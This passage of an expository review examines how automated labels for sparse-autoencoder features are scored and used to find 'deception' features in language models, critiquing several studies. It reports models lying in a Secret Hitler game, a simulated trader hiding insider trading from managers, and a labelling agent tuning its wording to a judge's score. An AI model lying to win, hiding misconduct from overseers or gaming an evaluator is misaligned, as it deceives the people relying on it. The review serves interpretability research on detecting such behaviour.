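Even when a label describes its feature accurately, a good score does not guarantee that the label reveals anything about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also used the original models as they were before the first step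 of training. They trained SAEs on all of these, had Llama 3.1 70B write labels, and scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random input vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. The scores for this control fell to near chance.

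The control suggests that the good scores come from features that respond to single words, which are easy to label. An SAE can find such features even in a network with random weights, because the network still turns the same word into similar activity each time. One feature from an untrained model activates on "papers" and is correctly labelled as being about that word. This label describes a fact about the text, since the model had not yet learned anything. Other labels are wrong. In a randomised model, one feature's top examples contain "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, but its label describes people or entities with authority over something.

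Heap and colleagues did find differences between trained and random models. The gap between them was wider in smaller models, and only trained models produced features that responded to many different words and still had labels that scored well. They argue that an average score hides this difference, not that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* when they randomized part of the SAE instead of the model. They restricted either the directions of the SAE's features or their pattern of activation to random values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90.

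### Careful labels with low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne also compared labels written by Delphi, by experienced interpretability researchers, and by an AI agent. The researchers used Neuronpedia to try out their own sentences and steer the model, and the agent could run similar experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged all three sets of labels on 27 features. The embedding score in the table measures whether a label's numerical representation is closer to those of activating texts than to those of other texts, and it doesn't use a judge.

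| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Best overall on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 feature |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 features |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 features |

The human labels scored little better than chance on detection, apparently because they were more complete. Delphi's label for feature 1, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% although it omits "thus far" and "to date", presumably because these phrases were rare in the test. The human label covered all three phrases and specified which word in each activates the feature, but it scored 59%. For feature 11, the human label described the next word that the feature predicts and scored 55%, while Delphi's label described the preceding text and scored 85.5%.

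Parkhamchuk and Payne think the judge misapplies the human labels because of their qualifications. When people look beyond the strongest activations, they find exceptions and add them to the label, and a longer label is harder to apply to a text. This fits the embedding scores, where the human labels come within two points of Delphi's. But the evidence is limited. The study covered only 27 features, and the researchers used their own criteria to decide that the human labels were better. Haiku also judged Delphi labels that it had written itself. Paulo and colleagues found that larger judges give higher scores, so a stronger judge might apply the human labels more accurately.

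Using the score as a target made the problem worse. As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because such labels scored well with the judge. On feature 7, the agent tested four theories, then made 45 attempts to reword its answer, for a gain of 2%. It rarely used its steering tool, since knowing a feature's effect on the output did not raise the score. A simple script outscored both Delphi and the agent by trying several labelling strategies and keeping whichever scored highest. McCann expects selecting any labelling model by detection scores to have the same effect, favouring generic descriptions over ones that single out a feature.

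### What information the scores carry

The scores should not be dismissed altogether, because the labels plainly contain information about the features and the scores reflect it. The simplest way to check this is to give each feature another feature's label. On web text, where centring can't help, Jev's correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Chen found a smaller but still clear difference with the open model Llama 3.1 8B, 0.194 against 0.019. In a separate detection test on 50 features, where the texts carry no marks, Jev's balanced accuracy was 0.803 with real labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones.

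Scores also agree to some extent with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted particular texts, about 700 in all. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. These correlations are respectable, but the raters judged whether a label fitted the text in front of them, and a label that is too broad would usually fit.

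A shuffled label is usually about a different subject, so it is easy to outscore. Choosing between two plausible labels for the same feature is much harder. Chen had Jev score all 105 labels that Neuronpedia holds for the 49 features, most of which have two labels. When Chen split the test texts in half, the best-scoring label differed between the halves for 25% to 31% of the features. With about ten texts per feature, the test could not reliably identify the better label.

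The score of a single feature can also depend heavily on which texts the test happens to include. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored about 250 features in each of two models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within features}}}$$

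A reliability of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and the researchers call anything below 0.5 poor. When they reworded the labels without changing the meaning, detection was reliable, at 0.82 for one model and 0.93 for the other. Fuzzing's reliability was only 0.24 and 0.27, so its scores depended on the wording as well as the meaning. When they drew a new random sample of activating texts from the same collection, detection's reliability fell to 0.18 and 0.07, and simulation's to about zero. For both methods, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

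Average scores hide this instability. For the smaller model, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different text collections, while scores for individual features rose and fell. In Chen's comparison, which held the labels fixed, scores were more consistent, with reliability estimates of around 0.9 when the test texts were split in half. The instability therefore depends on the set-up, but a reader who sees a single score in a library cannot tell how much of it is due to chance.

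### What a score filter removes and what it lets through

Paulo and colleagues write that bad labels are easy to filter out because scoring costs little. This is true of some kinds of bad label. A minimum score should remove most labels unrelated to their features, as the shuffled-label tests show. It should also remove many of the labels that a pipeline writes for features with no clear pattern, since no description would help the judge much.

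Filtering by explanation score removes some features and labels worth keeping. The Gemma feature that promotes words about reputation had a detection score of only 0.6. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and a test of how well a description predicts the effects of steering, so the features that a fuzzing filter discards are, on average, somewhat easier to explain by what they do. A detection cutoff of 80% would also have discarded the human labels for features 1 and 11 and kept Delphi's.

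A label that passes can still be wrong in most of the ways described in the previous section. A label that is too broad passes if the test uses random texts for comparison, and one that is too narrow passes if the missing cases are rare. Leaving out the feature's effect on the output doesn't lower a label's score, because detection and fuzzing don't test that effect. Huang and colleagues changed the values of the high-scoring GPT-2 neurons and found no evidence that the model used those neurons to represent the labelled concepts.

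A high score also does not show that a label applies to only one feature. A detection score depends only on the label and on which texts activate the feature, so two features that share both must get the same score. McCann proposes testing each label on pairs of similar features, using one text that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second. The label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 on this test if both features respond to plural nouns, however high its detection score. McCann has not yet run the test on automated labels.

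Another check is to write new texts from the label and see whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI had a model write ten sentences for each of 300 labels, and for a significant fraction of the labels, none of the sentences activated the feature. This may be partly because the model wrote poor sentences. Visitors to Neuronpedia can run the same test on a single feature. For the label "the word stop", one sentence about a bus stop would be enough to reveal the error.

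## Finding safety-relevant features by searching labels for a keyword

A dictionary of 65,536 features is too large to read through, so a researcher who wants to know how a model represents deception often starts by searching a feature library's labels for a keyword. The wording of the labels therefore determines which features the researcher examines.

### From a search term to a list of features

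The researcher searches the labels for a word such as "deception" and keeps the most promising matches, perhaps after a quick look at their example texts. From then on, the researcher calls these "the deception features" and reports any result about them as a result about deception in the model.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a study of lying by language models, searches the labels of a Gemma dictionary with about 16,000 features for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". It also selects more than 100 features by hand from Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) uses features with labels about deception and roleplay from the same SAE. The label "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" appears in both studies, so a mistake in it would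 affect both.

A language model can also select the features. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, the Qwen Team had a judge model read each feature's description and score its relevance to safety training. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) applies a similar test to Neuronpedia's labels and counts 54,390 safety features on a single set of prompts, which is more labels than anyone will check by hand.

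### How many of the hits are correct

Two kinds of label error matter for a search. A label can fail to mention deception when the feature is about deception, and it can mention deception when the feature is about something else. The share of hits that are correct depends on both, and on how rare deception features are:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here π is the prevalence, the share of all features that are about deception. The hit rate h is the share of those features whose labels mention deception, and the false-label rate f is the share of the other features whose labels mention it.

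Suppose that 60 of 65,536 features are about deception, that 60% of these have a label that mentions it, and that 0.1% of the other features' labels mention it by mistake. The search returns 36 correct hits and about 65 false ones (0.1% of 65,476), so only about a third of the hits are correct. It also misses 24 deception features, even though the labels correctly show whether a feature is about deception for 99.9% of the dictionary.

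The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Correct hits | False hits | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 36 | 65 | 35% |
| Every deception feature has a correct label | 60 | 65 | 48% |
| False-label rate of 0.01% | 36 | 7 | 85% |
| False-label rate of 1% | 36 | 655 | 5% |
| 600 deception features instead of 60 | 360 | 65 | 85% |

Even if every deception feature were labeled correctly, more than half of the hits would be wrong. The rate at which other features are wrongly labeled as deception matters far more, because it applies to a thousand times as many features. Searches for common subjects return a much smaller share of wrong hits, so a researcher who has had good results with "cities" or "biology" may trust the method too much when looking for something rare.

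These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for deception. If 11% of labels are inaccurate, as in the sample that Meng and colleagues inspected, a false-label rate of 0.1% would mean that about one inaccurate label in 110 mentions deception. That share may be too high, but mistakes probably aren't spread evenly across subjects. A labelling model is more likely to write "deception" for a feature about secrecy, fiction or political scandal than for one about cooking, and errors between such related subjects are also the hardest to spot.

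Reading the example texts before accepting a hit can filter out false ones. If a reader accepts nine in ten of the correct hits and one in ten of the false ones, 32 correct and 7 false hits remain, and the share correct rises to 83%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the reader sees much the same examples as the labelling model did and may make the same mistakes. Testing the feature on new texts is a better check. The Qwen Team has a model write prompts from each chosen description and keeps only the prompts that activate the feature. However, no check on the hits can recover the 24 features the search missed.

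There is evidence that label searches can still be useful. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Goodfire's labels to search for texts with a given property, such as a particular tone or style of reasoning. They found the features whose labels were closest to the query and ranked texts by a weighted sum of those features' activations. On six collections of 10,000 texts each, this generally matched or beat standard search methods. Because the ranking combines several features, it can still work when a few labels are wrong, whereas a claim about one named feature depends on that feature's label being right.

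In the same experiment, Jiang and colleagues relabelled every feature using two large text collections. The search then improved on texts similar to those collections, and because the features had not changed, the improvement came entirely from the labels.

### Texts about lying and texts that lie

A search for "deception" may return a correctly labelled feature that responds to text about deception, when the researcher wants one that responds to deceptive text. Text about deception is easy for a labelling model to recognise because it contains words like "betrayed" and "fraud". Deceptive text may contain no such words. For example, "I am a Liberal" is a lie only if the speaker is not a Liberal, and a fragment of a few dozen tokens rarely shows whether that is the case.

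A feature might activate whenever the model asserts something it represents as false. Its top examples could include a sales pitch, a character's alibi and a wrong answer to a history question. A labelling model would either fail to identify what these have in common or produce a superficial label such as "confident first-person statements". The hit rate h is therefore likely to be lowest for the features that safety researchers most want to find.

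This difficulty doesn't affect every kind of conduct. In one search, Jiang and colleagues used the query "model stuck in repetitive loop". A conventional search method returned a document about repetitive loops, while the search using SAE features returned a document that was itself stuck in one. The dictionary has a feature whose label matches the query almost exactly. A labelling model can recognise repetition from the text alone, but recognising a lie usually requires facts from outside the text.

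Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, show how topic and conduct can be confused. They gave Qwen3-4B a random string, told it the string needed to stay hidden, and had a user ask for it. They counted a reply as deceptive if it did not reveal the string. Starting from words in the prompt such as "hidden" and "confidential", they followed the connections in attribution graphs and noted features linked to negation, concealment and secrecy. They kept the features that changed the outcome under steering, which left 112 "deception features".

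The two features that Lim and colleagues found most central are labeled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". The labels may be accurate, but the prompts are about keeping a secret, and a model that withholds a password as instructed need not be lying to anyone. They define deception broadly enough to include this, so their wording is consistent. But a reader who sees the 112 features listed under "deception" could easily assume that they also activate when a model makes a false statement, which the experiment did not test.

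Selecting features by name also limits what such a study can discover. Lim and colleagues drew their control groups from the same list of 112 features, leaving out the ones under test. This comparison can show that some features on the list have more effect than others, but not whether features with unrelated names would have worked equally well. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that deception features have no standard definition and that their manual selection may be biased.

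Vivid labels probably make researchers more likely to overlook relevant features. A researcher who finds a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" has little reason to examine one labelled "reassuring a doubtful listener", although the second could matter more when a model lies.

### What an empty result can mean

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The model may not represent the concept as a single direction, the SAE may not have learned that direction, or the dictionary may contain the feature under a label that doesn't mention the concept.

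A keyword search of Goodfire's library may miss a harmful feature because Goodfire removed it. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary, and suggest that such removals may explain the gap. The gap is 6.1% of the dictionary, so the roughly 3.5% of features that Goodfire left out of the SAE would explain only a little over half of it. Whether or not removals explain the whole gap, a search for a dangerous concept in this library is more likely to find nothing than a search for a harmless one.

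The same uncertainty arises when the search finds a feature but the feature stays inactive on texts where a researcher expects it to activate. The label may be false, it may accurately describe a topic that the texts don't discuss, or the feature may miss part of its concept, as sensitivity tests by Tian and colleagues showed.

### Four dormant features in a game of lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues' study is the clearest published example of this problem. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions and one faction can win by getting its hidden leader elected. The model receives a prewritten transcript of five rounds and part of a sixth. It plays the Fascist Leader, who is running for president, and two other players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches but state that nobody enforces this. The model can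 admit its role and probably lose, or lie and possibly win.

All 38 models that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested lied at least once, although they ran only between two and 30 trials on each. Grok 3 lied in only two of its ten trials. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, so, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge, the game shows that models will lie when the instructions favour it, not that they do so spontaneously.

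They then looked at whether features with relevant labels were active in a Gemma model during the lies.

| Feature | Label | Reported activity |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | dormant in most examples |
| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | dormant in most examples |
| 6442 | deception and manipulation | dormant in most examples |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | dormant in most examples |
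| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | reliably active |

The four dormant features also stayed inactive on selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which a simulated stock trader hid its insider trading from its managers. DeLeeuw and colleagues concluded that automated labels fail to capture strategic dishonesty. In a separate test, steering features with deception labels in Llama 3.3 70B did not reliably stop the model from lying.

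The result is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper does not report how many transcripts went into the comparison, how strongly the features activated or what counted as dormant. It gives no layer for the five features, and an index number alone does not identify a feature because each layer has its own dictionary. An appendix states that features 14971 and 1741 were "consistently flagged", along with 5665. This may only mean that the keyword search kept returning them, but if it means that they activated, it contradicts the main text.

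DeLeeuw and colleagues also do not separate activations on the prompt from activations on the model's reply, which makes their results harder to interpret. The prompt introduces "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and repeatedly refers to secret loyalties and hidden agendas, so a feature for the topic of deception should activate somewhere in it. If feature 14971 did not activate even there, its label is wrong or the feature is very insensitive. If they measured only the reply, we would expect a correctly labeled topic feature to be inactive, because a player who claims to be an honest Liberal does not talk about deception. The secrecy feature is ambiguous for the same reason, since it may have responded to the game's theme and not to the lie.

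The findings therefore have at least two possible explanations. The labels may be false, and the four features may have little to do with deception. This would not be surprising, because with the numbers in the worked example, a random sample of five hits would contain four or more false ones about 40% of the time. Or the labels may be correct, but the model's lying may not involve the topics they describe. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be bad and that lying may be spread over many features. The model may also treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is part of the role.

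DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report two simple controls that would help distinguish these accounts. The first is to test the features on ordinary stories about betrayal and fraud. If they activate there, the labels are right about the topic. The second is to give the model the same transcript but make it a real Liberal, so that it could make the same claim truthfully. Any feature that tracks lying should then be less active than before.

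The paper's narrow finding, that these features were mostly inactive during these lies, would still hold if the labels were corrected, because it depends only on the features' index numbers. But if the four labels are false, the experiment has not yet tested a deception feature, so it does not support the broader claim in the subtitle that current safety tools are "blind" to strategic lying.

### Ranking features without using their labels

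DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried a method that does not rely on labels to choose features. They wrote 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted a Llama 70B model's responses into three groups. In some the model made the trade, in others it found the trade without making it, and in most it refused. For each feature, they calculated the difference in average activation between the first and last groups:

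$$\text{difference} = |\text{mean}_{\text{trade}} - \text{mean}_{\text{refusal}}|$$

They did this with a labelled SAE for an 8B Llama model and an unlabelled one for the 70B model. For both models, trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters in two-dimensional plots of the activations.

The features with the largest differences in the labelled SAE were "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". DeLeeuw and colleagues take these as a sign that the SAE captures "meaningful ethical decision-making patterns". But unlike a refusal, a response that places a trade has to name a stock and a quantity, so features for quantities and trade orders would separate the two groups even if the model had no concept of ethics. The comparison also doesn't isolate deception, because making an illegal trade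 is different from lying about it.

This method avoids the selection effect of a keyword search, because false or missing labels can't change which features are selected. The finding that the two groups differ would hold even if every label were wrong. However, any explanation of what the selected features mean depends on their labels. If "Securities market regulation" is a bad label, the list is still correct but the explanation of it is wrong. With the unlabelled SAE, DeLeeuw and colleagues could show a difference but had no names for the features behind it.

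*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) starts from features that its method has already identified, then uses a language model to pick out those whose Neuronpedia labels relate to safety. It presents this as evidence that the features capture safety concepts, and adds steering experiments. The label filter alone is weak evidence, since a large enough set of features will include some with safety-related labels by chance.

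The contrast in DeLeeuw and colleagues' results could be due to their methods alone. They attribute it to the two settings, and suggest that SAEs may work better in structured domains such as finance than in adversarial games. But they changed the method along with the setting. The keyword method failed in both settings, since their labelled deception features also did not activate on the insider-trading examples they tried, and they tested the ranking method in only one.

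### What contrasting examples select

The ranking method is one of those that *Qwen-Scope* calls contrastive. A researcher collects texts that have a property and texts that don't, then looks for features that activate differently on the two sets. *SAFER* (2025) applies this approach to models that score other models' responses, because interpreting tens of thousands of features one by one would be impractical. It ranks features by how differently they activate on the preferred and rejected responses in safety data.

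The Qwen Team used a contrastive method to detect toxic text. For each feature, they subtracted the share of clean texts that activate it from the share of toxic texts that do:

$$\Delta = P(\text{active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{clean})$$

They computed this from 2,000 texts of each kind, kept the few features with the highest values, and classified a new text as toxic if any of them activated. They did not need to know what any feature meant. They also tested the selected features on new texts, which was not done in the insider-trading analysis. On 1,000 held-out English texts, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that were toxic with the share of toxic texts caught, exceeded 0.90.

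A contrast still picks up anything that differs between the two sets. The English features worked fairly well for Russian and French but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Some probably respond to English insult words as well as to toxicity in general.

A tighter contrast removes some of these side effects. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave models factual statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and told them either to judge each statement truthfully or to lie. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements fell from 97% to 10% when it was told to lie, so it was following the instruction. Because the statements were the same in both conditions, their subject matter cannot explain why some features changed most.

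Features that differ in activity between the deceptive and truthful prompts could still be responding to the instruction, since only the deceptive prompt calls the model "dishonest" and tells it to be "deceptive". Long and colleagues measured activity at the last token before the answer, which reduces the direct influence of those words but doesn't remove it, because information from earlier tokens carries forward. Selecting features by comparing examples can therefore still confuse the topic of deception with deceptive conduct, and later tests have cast doubt on some features that researchers had linked to reasoning by the same method.

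### How far the two methods agree

No published study appears to report how many features a keyword search and a contrast both select. The closest measurement is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts in text and for steering. They sampled 500 concepts for each layer they tested from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma dictionaries, and had GPT-4o mini write texts that express each one. They then compared how well each concept was detected by the feature that carries its label, which a keyword searcher would use, and by whichever feature best separated 72 texts with the concept from 72 without it.

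| How the feature was chosen | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| By its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| By labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so a feature chosen by its label detects the concept, but not very well. Another feature in the same dictionary usually does much better. The gap between them directly measures how much a searcher loses by trusting the label, across concepts in general instead of a few chosen by hand. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the labels, which they find skewed towards individual tokens and away from abstract ideas.

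The size of the gap is uncertain because GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts with the concept, while the Gemma model under test wrote those without it. The selection could therefore favour features that respond to GPT-4o mini's style. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on the same test, almost the same as the features chosen by example. However, the final test included difficult cases, in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in a different sense, and these should lower the score of a feature that only recognises that model's style.

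The advantage disappears for steering, where both methods scored about equally badly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features with the highest contrast scores are not the best ones to steer. The inputs that activate a feature can differ from the effects of steering it, so researchers need to decide what the features are for before using a list built from examples to check a keyword search.

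Measuring the overlap between the two methods would take little work, because *Qwen-Scope* already uses both on the same 8B model, selecting toxicity features by contrast and safety features by description. Running both methods on a single concept and counting the shared features would show how much the choice of method matters. The comparison would also give a rough estimate of the hit rate and the false-label rate if someone then tested the features that only one method selected.

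In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024), Anthropic researchers looked for safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet mainly by giving the model a prompt about a concept and inspecting the features that activated most strongly. They used automated labels to see quickly what each feature might represent, and compare a label to a helpful "variable name" in a program. The five most active features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" included one for that particular bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for famous landmarks. Because a feature has to activate on relevant text before anyone reads its label, this method excludes most of the false hits that a keyword search would return.

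## Steering experiments that take their meaning from a label

Researchers who find features by keyword often then steer them. If the model behaves differently, the feature has an effect, which is stronger evidence than seeing it active during a lie. But the experiment only changes a direction in the model's activity, and interpreting the result as a finding about deception or honesty depends on the label.

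### From a direction to a concept

Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here h is the activity at one token, d is the feature's direction, and α is the strength the researcher chooses. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The label does not appear in the equation, so correcting the label would not change the model's output.

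When a steering experiment relies on a feature's label, the argument is usually that feature F is labelled X and changing F changes behaviour Y, so X controls Y. Suppose that suppressing a feature labelled "politeness" stops a model from apologising, and someone later finds that "formal correspondence" is a better label. Suppressing the feature still works for anyone who wants fewer apologies, but the experiment no longer supports the claim that politeness caused them.

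The argument can fail even if the label accurately describes the texts that activate the feature, because steering depends on how the feature affects the output. A test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often this happens. A judge model had to match labels to steered texts. Assuming it guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the right texts, it recognised them for just under a quarter of the Gemma features with ordinary labels. The test was noisy, but ordinary labels are weak evidence about what steering will do.

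A negative result depends on the label even more than a positive one. If steering feature F, labelled X, leaves behaviour Y unchanged, a researcher may conclude that X does not control Y. But if the label is wrong, the experiment may not have changed X at all, and the researcher has learned little except that F doesn't control Y. With a positive result, the researcher can still use F to control Y even if the label is wrong.

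Two studies of Llama 3.3 70B, one with a positive result and the other with a negative result, used Goodfire's SAE to steer the feature labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods".

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

The positive result comes from *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), by Cameron Berg, Diogo de Lucena and Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio. They first prompted GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focusing and then asked about any direct experience. The models described an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. With control prompts, all but one model almost never did.

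Berg and colleagues used Llama to test whether these claims were roleplay, because they could steer its features. After the same kind of prompt, they asked Llama whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly. They varied single features between −0.6 and +0.6, a range they describe as stable for this SAE. They also drew two to four features at random from their set of deception and roleplay features and steered them together, with 50 trials in each direction. Llama answered yes in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and in 16% with them amplified.

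Berg and colleagues argue that if the model's claims to have experiences had been roleplay, amplifying these features should have produced more such claims. Since it produced fewer, they suggest that the result, taken at face value, means the model may be roleplaying when it denies having experiences. They do not conclude that the model is conscious.

Berg and colleagues then applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A judge model rated 44% of answers truthful under suppression and 20% under amplification. Suppression did better in 28 of the 29 subject categories that allowed a comparison. They take this as a sign that the features may track honesty in general.

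Berg and colleagues' main argument relies on a surprising result. One of the six features they illustrate is labeled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". If that describes what the feature does, amplifying it should make the model more likely to pass as a conscious being, but it had the opposite effect. They treat results like this as a discovery about the model's denials, though we would also expect them if the label did not describe the feature's effect.

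### What their controls rule out

Berg and colleagues ran more checks than many steering studies do. They repeated the steering with three control prompts, 20 trials each: one about Roman history, one about consciousness as a concept, and one with no preparation. Llama reported no experience in any of them, whether the features were suppressed or amplified, so suppression does not make the model claim consciousness in every conversation.

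The researchers also considered whether suppression simply weakens the model's safety training, since such training teaches many models to deny being conscious. To test this, they steered the same features on prompts for other content that safety training discourages, and a judge rated the responses from 1 to 5.

| Type of content | Features amplified | Features suppressed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
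| Toxic | 2.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Political | 1.90 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Self-harm | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Sexual | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Violent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

If suppressing the features removed safety training in general, scores should be higher under suppression. They are equal or lower, which counts against that explanation. Berg and colleagues describe the table as showing no systematic effect, but this understates the full-point rise in the toxic content score under amplification.

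All of these checks change the prompt but steer the same features. None keeps the self-referential prompt and steers unrelated features, such as ones for food or punctuation, at the same strength. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how unusual a gap of 96% to 16% is.

The six illustrated features provide some indirect evidence, because suppressing each one raised the rate of affirmations and amplifying each one lowered it. If unrelated features were equally likely to shift the rate either way, all six would agree only about one time in 32. But Berg and colleagues present the six as representative examples from a larger set, and features with such similar labels may have overlapping directions, so they are not six independent tests. The agreement suggests that the features share something that affects the answer, but it doesn't show what that is.

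The link to honesty is weaker. The TruthfulQA test compares two steered versions of the model, and the paper's text gives no score for the unsteered one. Suppression may have improved the answers, amplification may have worsened them, or both may have worsened them by different amounts. The judge also had to classify every answer as either "truthful" or "deceptive", which left no category for an honest mistake or a garbled reply. A feature that impaired factual recall when amplified would have produced the same pattern.

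### Lies that steering did not stop

DeLeeuw and colleagues had found that four deception-labelled features were mostly inactive when Gemma lied. They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying, using a version of their game that replaced political factions with snails and slugs so that political bias would not affect the result. The model leads the slugs, and without steering it claims to be a snail.

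The researchers steered more than 100 hand-picked features with labels about deception, identity, scheming and concealment. Goodfire's scale runs from −1, which they describe as complete suppression, to +1. None of the features returned by a search for deception stopped the lie at −1. With "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", the model lied at both ends of the scale. Sometimes the wording of the lie changed, and sometimes the reply became incoherent. The feature "Deceptive or manipulative tricks" produced an open lie at −1 and incoherent text at +1.

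To show that the tool worked, they steered a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" and stopped the model from mentioning bananas. This is a useful check on the software, but stopping a lie is harder. A model can avoid a topic by avoiding a few words, but a lie such as "I am a Snail" contains no word connected with deception.

The exceptions, which DeLeeuw and colleagues report in an appendix, are more informative than the general failure:

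- Suppressing three features as far as possible at the same time occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged the model's coherence.
- Amplifying "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise produced no deception.
- Amplifying "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to guilt-ridden admissions that resembled public apologies.

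The last of these features had a larger effect on honesty than most of the features whose labels mention honesty. A researcher who steered only the features found by searching for "deception" would not have tried it. The label may correctly describe the texts that activate the feature, since public apologies are formal declarations, without indicating what the feature does.

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran few trials and give no success rates for the steering. They acknowledge that when the replies were incoherent, the steering may have switched off something needed for lying, along with much else. The instruction to play ruthlessly may also have been too strong an incentive for one feature to overcome.

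### The same feature in both studies

The conclusions of both studies change with the labels, while the measurements stay the same.

| Measurement | If the labels describe what the features do | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Llama affirms consciousness in 96% of trials under suppression and 16% under amplification | Llama affirms consciousness more often when it is less inclined to deceive or play a role | Something else about these features changes how Llama answers the question |
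| Llama gives truthful answers to 44% of TruthfulQA questions under suppression and 20% under amplification | Deception features also affect honesty about facts | The features affect accuracy for an unknown reason |
| Llama keeps lying in the game when features are steered one at a time | The lie does not depend on any one of these deception features | The experiment has not yet steered a deception feature |

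Even correct labels would not settle whether a model is conscious, because a model that has stopped deceiving can still be wrong about itself, as people often are.

The feature labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" offers the most useful comparison because both groups steered it on its own. Berg and colleagues found that suppressing it brought affirmations of consciousness close to their maximum, while DeLeeuw and colleagues found that suppressing it more strongly did not stop a plain lie. If this feature controlled a general willingness to deceive, steering it should have had an obvious effect in a game about lying. Both results make sense if it controls something narrower, such as how much the model writes about trickery or how it presents itself.

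The studies do not contradict each other, because they used different prompts and DeLeeuw and colleagues steered at ±1, outside the range that Berg and colleagues considered stable. A useful follow-up would exchange the methods, running the snail game with small groups of features at ±0.5 and asking the consciousness question while steering the banana feature.

No published study appears to have repeated the consciousness experiment with unrelated features. Doing so is harder because the original paper describes its six example features by label instead of index number. Neuronpedia now has its own labels for this SAE, so a search there for the old wording may not find the same feature.

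### Other explanations for the change in self-reports

Steering can make a model more likely to agree with strange statements, whichever concept the researcher adds. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes a control in which steered models answered whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The models always said no without steering, but with it the share of yes answers peaked at 12% to 16% at one layer. This is too small to explain a rate of 96%, and a general tendency to say yes should also have appeared with Berg and colleagues' control prompts. Still, a yes from a steered model can mean very little, and it would have been easy to ask Llama an absurd yes-or-no question after the self-referential prompt as well.

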